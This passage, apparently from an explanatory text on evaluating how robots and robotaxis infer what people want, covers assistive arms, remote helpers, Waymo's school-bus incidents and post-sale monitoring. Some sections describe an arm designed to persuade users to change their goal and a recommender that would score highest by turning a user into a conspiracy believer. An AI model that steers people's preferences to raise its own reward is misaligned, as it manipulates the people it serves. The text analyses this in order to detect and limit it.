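The calculation assumes that the person is noisily rational and that their objective depends only on features in the robot's model. If the model leaves out a feature that matters to the person, the robot could stop asking questions too early.

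### When the person adapts to the machine

Even perfect agreement between a machine's prediction and a person's final choice can mislead a tester, because the machine may have influenced the choice. Suppose the arm predicts that a user wants the cup and starts moving towards it. The user wanted the plate but decides that the cup will do, so the prediction is recorded as correct. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses the term *co-adaptation* for the process in which people and robots change their behaviour or their understanding of the task at the same time.

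In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot arm that tries to change the user's goal. It is meant for cases where the robot has information the user lacks, such as that one of two bottles is too heavy to lift safely. The arm estimates which bottle the user wants and how willing they are to switch. It gets 11 points for the bottle it considers better and 10 for the other, and loses up to 0.32 points for each step in which it seems to disagree with the user. About three steps of clear disagreement cancel the advantage of the better bottle, so the arm goes to the bottle the user wants if they seem unlikely to switch.

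The researchers asked 51 people which bottle they wanted to clear from a table first, then set the robot arm to treat the other one as better. Each person did the task three times. Of the 16 who used the arm that tried to persuade them, 12 ended up with the arm's bottle at least once, and nine did so in the last trial. Of the 17 whose arm followed their wishes, only two changed their choice. Trust in the two arms did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire about trust might not have revealed the influence.

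A tester who judged the first arm only by the bottle people took in the last trial would have found that its preferred bottle matched the "user's goal" in nine of 16 cases, although all 16 people had originally wanted the other bottle. The researchers could detect the change because they had asked people beforehand which bottle they wanted and had a comparison group. The participants knew that the arm might not follow their inputs, and had little reason to care which bottle went first. People would probably resist more if the choice mattered to them, such as when choosing their own dinner.

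A tester can limit the problem by recording the person's goal before the machine moves and by withholding help in a random share of trials. If people choose the cup 50% of the time without help and 65% with it, the help is probably influencing their choice. Over many sessions, even the goals people state beforehand may shift towards what the machine does well, so the comparison group should include people who haven't used it.

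### Systems that shift preferences

The danger is greater when designers train a system on people's reactions to it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it also turns him into a believer, so the system gains 100 points for each later one. Over more than two steps, a system that adds up Bob's reactions at each moment scores highest by always showing him conspiracy theories.

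Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would remove the reward for changing his mind in this case. But the system can then keep acting on preferences he would have outgrown. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him those theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining success when preferences can change. Each either encourages the system to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing.

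Their argument uses simple models, and their examples are mostly recommendation systems and chatbots. A robot arm has little opportunity to change what someone wants during a ten-second reach, but a taxi service that trains its cars on ratings from regular passengers has more. It could raise its ratings by learning where passengers like to get out, or by getting them used to the places where stopping is easiest for the car. It would be impossible to tell from the ratings alone which had happened.

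### What instructed users can show

Laboratory tests with instructed users are still the best way to compare two systems fairly, because everyone has the same goals in the same scene. Testers can check whether the arm infers a known goal correctly, and measure how soon it does so and how much time a wrong guess wastes. They can also create rare situations, such as a change of target halfway through a reach, instead of waiting months for enough of them to happen.

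Such tests can't show how often those situations occur in daily life. Participants may also put up with an hour of clumsy help that they would switch off at home. A short study can't show whether people come to rely on the arm, learn to exaggerate their movements for it, or stop attempting tasks it handles badly.

A robot arm's accuracy can differ between the laboratory and the home just because people reach for different things. Suppose an arm identifies the intended target 95% of the time in a laboratory where every target is on its list. If one reach in ten at home is for something that isn't on the list, and the arm does as well as before on the rest, it will be right 85.5% of the time.

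## Watching for wrong inferences in service

If an arm's accuracy falls from 95% in the laboratory to 85.5% at home, the designer will learn of the drop only from what the arm records at home. Nobody assigns goals to people in daily use, so the designer has no known goal to check each inference against and has to recognise wrong ones from the machine's records and from what the person did next.

### What to record

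A useful record has four parts: the input, the belief, the action and the person's correction. For the user who wanted a napkin that wasn't on the arm's list, the record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Two left pushes on the joystick |
| Belief | Cup 98%, plate 2%, no other goals listed |
| Action | Moved towards the cup after the second push |
| Correction | User kept pushing left past the cup and picked up a napkin |

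These entries show that the arm was confident but wrong, and that its list lacked the napkin. Without the recorded belief, the same entries could come from an arm that gave the cup only 55% and started helping too soon, which would need a higher threshold rather than a longer list. The arm has to save its belief before the correction arrives, because the correction changes that belief.

A taxi should also keep the passenger's original words. If it stores "stop here" only as "stop", nobody can tell later that it left out the location.

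In December 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, questioned Waymo about robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator asked for the software version in each incident and for video from 30 seconds before a possible violation to 30 seconds after. It also asked for the car's planned paths, the time when the car requested remote help, and video of that help.

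The request also covers the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Designers need such totals too, because ten unwanted stops are alarming among 100 requests but much less so among 100,000.

A machine should save a random sample of ordinary trips or reaches, as well as the moments around a correction or a call for help. Keeping only those moments can save storage, but then the designer sees only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

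### What people's reactions show

Suppose a robot arm in a home reaches for objects 1,000 times and heads for the wrong one 100 times. Users correct it in half of those cases. They also correct it in 5% of the 900 correct reaches, because they have changed their minds or want the arm to avoid a vase. The record then contains 95 corrections, which is close to the true number of mistakes. But 45 of those corrections followed a correct inference, and 50 wrong inferences went uncorrected.

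A drop in corrections can also mislead. If an update makes the arm harder to push against, more users will give up and accept the wrong object, and the arm will appear to have improved.

Other reactions are also ambiguous:

| Reaction | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated command | The person hasn't had the response they expected | The car understood but is still looking for a safe place to stop |
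| Cancelled trip | The person no longer wants this ride | Their plans changed, or the wait was too long |
| Call for help | The person couldn't solve a problem alone | The problem has nothing to do with what the car inferred |

A company that counted every call from a rider as a misunderstanding would overcount them, because riders also call about other things. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes a frequent rider who used a Waymo's call button to report having stepped in dog mess just before getting in.

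What a person does after the reaction is usually better evidence of their intent than the reaction itself. A passenger who repeats "stop here" and gets out as soon as the car stops probably wanted to get out all along. If a passenger cancels a trip and immediately books another to an address across the road from the first, the first destination was probably wrong, though the passenger may have made the mistake rather than the car.

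Complaints to a city capture even less. Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars since July 2024 and classed about a third as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). The total includes only incidents that residents and city departments reported directly, and a rider dropped at the wrong corner is unlikely to report it to the city.

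### Riders who don't answer

A sleeping passenger gives the car no commands or corrections. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a man who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK.

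The assistants can also look at passengers through cabin cameras. If a passenger still doesn't respond, company rules often require a 911 call. Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, according to TTNews.

Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. A commander in the local emergency medical service said only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said at a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco would not give Bloomberg a figure. The companies publish no figures either, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per ride.

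The problem is older than these services. Digital Trends' *robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes an earlier letter in which San Francisco officials listed three cases within a couple of months where staff at Cruise, then Waymo's rival in the city, called 911 about riders who didn't answer the voice link.

If 3% of unresponsive riders need a hospital, calling 911 every time leads to about 32 unnecessary responses for each necessary one. Calling is still right if missing an emergency is more than 32 times as bad as an unnecessary response, and for a heart attack it surely is. However, the city pays for most of the response to the company's call. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by TTNews, argues that this leaves companies with less incentive to solve the problem themselves.

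Better evidence would help more than a different threshold. A sensor that could detect breathing would let the assistant rule out some emergencies, and a company employee could go and wake the rider. The company would also need the emergency services' records of who went to hospital, which it could compare with its cabin video to learn which signs distinguish sleep from illness.

Cabin monitoring can already reveal some emergencies. When a passenger gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, the car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant checked on the passenger and contacted 911. A passenger who lies still produces much less activity for such a system to detect.

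More monitoring also gives the company more rider behaviour that it could report to the police. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police about two 15-year-old riders who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. A camera used to detect illness would also record that behaviour.

### When a remote helper answers the car's question

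A car that needs advice might send a remote helper a question with a view of the scene, then decide what to do with the answer. Remote helpers can also do more than answer questions. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reported that after a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb.

Remote help has limits. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

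A remote assistant can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus in Austin that had stopped to pick up children on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

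A helper's mistaken answer was therefore part of this incident. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

Waymo gave a different explanation for why its cars passed buses the previous autumn. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the behaviour to new software for predicting what other road users intended. A car that had stopped for a bus could infer that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour, and the filing doesn't mention any error by a helper. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January incident.

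NHTSA is now examining whether that update was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and the agency has yet to determine their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. It is unclear whether the January mistake was rare.

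A car can limit the damage from wrong answers by treating every answer as evidence. Suppose the car is 90% sure that a bus is loading children, and it asks a helper who is right 99% of the time. If the helper answers "No", the probability that the bus is loading falls to about 8%. If passing a loading bus is 500 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should drive on only when that probability is below 0.2%, so it should keep waiting.

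A second "No" would lower the probability to 0.09%, but only if the two helpers made mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same blurred video may well make the same mistake. The NTSB's account doesn't include the car's own estimate or how the car weighed the answer.

The same reasoning applies when a helper has to judge what a passenger wants, such as whether a rider banging on the window wants to get out. The record should contain the question, the answer, what the helper could see and hear, and what the car did next. The bus in Austin had cameras that photographed passing cars, but a mistaken answer about a passenger is harder to discover afterwards because no camera can record what the rider wanted.

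### What carmakers must monitor under Regulation 171

In a car that the driver supervises, the driver should catch the system's mistakes. UN Regulation 171, which also governs when such a car may start a manoeuvre, therefore requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention. In the original 2024 text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the car monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking.

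At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who looks away for 5 seconds. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car must strengthen the warning within another 3 seconds and begin a safe stop within 10 seconds after that. At 130 km/h, a car can therefore travel about 650 metres with the driver's eyes off the road before it has to begin stopping.

Both checks are physical, according to the regulation's introduction, so a driver who holds the wheel and looks straight ahead while thinking about work passes them. A driver who has looked away can count as visually engaged again after looking back for as little as 200 milliseconds, if the manufacturer judges that long enough for the situation. Manufacturers must also have ways to deal with repeated short glances away and long periods without driver input.

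Carmakers must also monitor the system after sale. They must notify the approval authority as soon as practical about any *safety-critical occurrence* they learn of, if the system was on at the time or in the 5 seconds before. A safety-critical occurrence is a collision in which someone needed medical help, or one that set off airbags or similar protection. The carmaker then investigates whether the system was involved and, if it was a likely cause, reports what it intends to change.

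At least once a year, the carmaker must also report:

- the number of safety-critical occurrences it knows of
- how many vehicles have the system, and how far they drove with it active or ready
- how often a car had to respond to an unavailable driver
- how often the system switched itself or a feature off, and why
- the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the system had detected

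Only the last item comes close to recording a disagreement between driver and system, and it is ambiguous, because the driver may want to speed or the system may have misread a sign. The list omits how often drivers override the system or ignore its proposals. If a car starts a lane change the driver doesn't want, and the driver steers back safely, the carmaker doesn't have to report it. An authority can agree on additional data with a carmaker, and overrides would be a good first choice.

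### Mistakes that never reach a crash report

Crash reporting alerts regulators to crashes quickly. Waymo told NHTSA about the child in Santa Monica on the day of the collision and filed the mandatory report five days later, according to NHTSA. By contrast, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for opening the school bus investigation on 17 October 2025. The first incident that Waymo later linked to the fault had happened on 22 September. Waymo had found it through its own monitoring, and there was no crash to report.

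Wrong inferences about the person whom the machine serves are even less likely to appear in crash reports:

| Wrong inference | What remains in the machine's records |
|---|---|
| The taxi stops at a kerb the passenger didn't want, and the passenger gets out anyway | A completed trip |
| The arm fetches the cup, and the user who wanted the napkin accepts it | A successful reach |
| The car speeds up for a passenger who looked impatient but was anxious | A higher speed and no complaint |
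| The car silences a lane-departure warning for a driver who is drifting by accident, and the driver recovers | An apparently intended drift |
| The car holds back a driver who pressed the accelerator on purpose | An apparent pedal error |

In each case the record contains the machine's interpretation of the event. Training the next version on these records would teach it to repeat the mistakes. People who stop using the machine because of such mistakes also stop adding to the records, so the data come increasingly from people it serves well.

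Asking people can recover some of what is missing. Suppose a taxi service has 20,000 trips in a week and asks the riders on 200 of them, chosen at random, where they had wanted to get out. If 12 name somewhere other than where the car stopped, the service can estimate that it stopped in the wrong place on about 1,200 trips, and probably on between 500 and 1,900, though it might have received only 60 complaints. Some riders won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. The wording of the question also matters. A rider who walked back 150 metres in good weather may say they were satisfied with the trip but can still point to the kerb they wanted.
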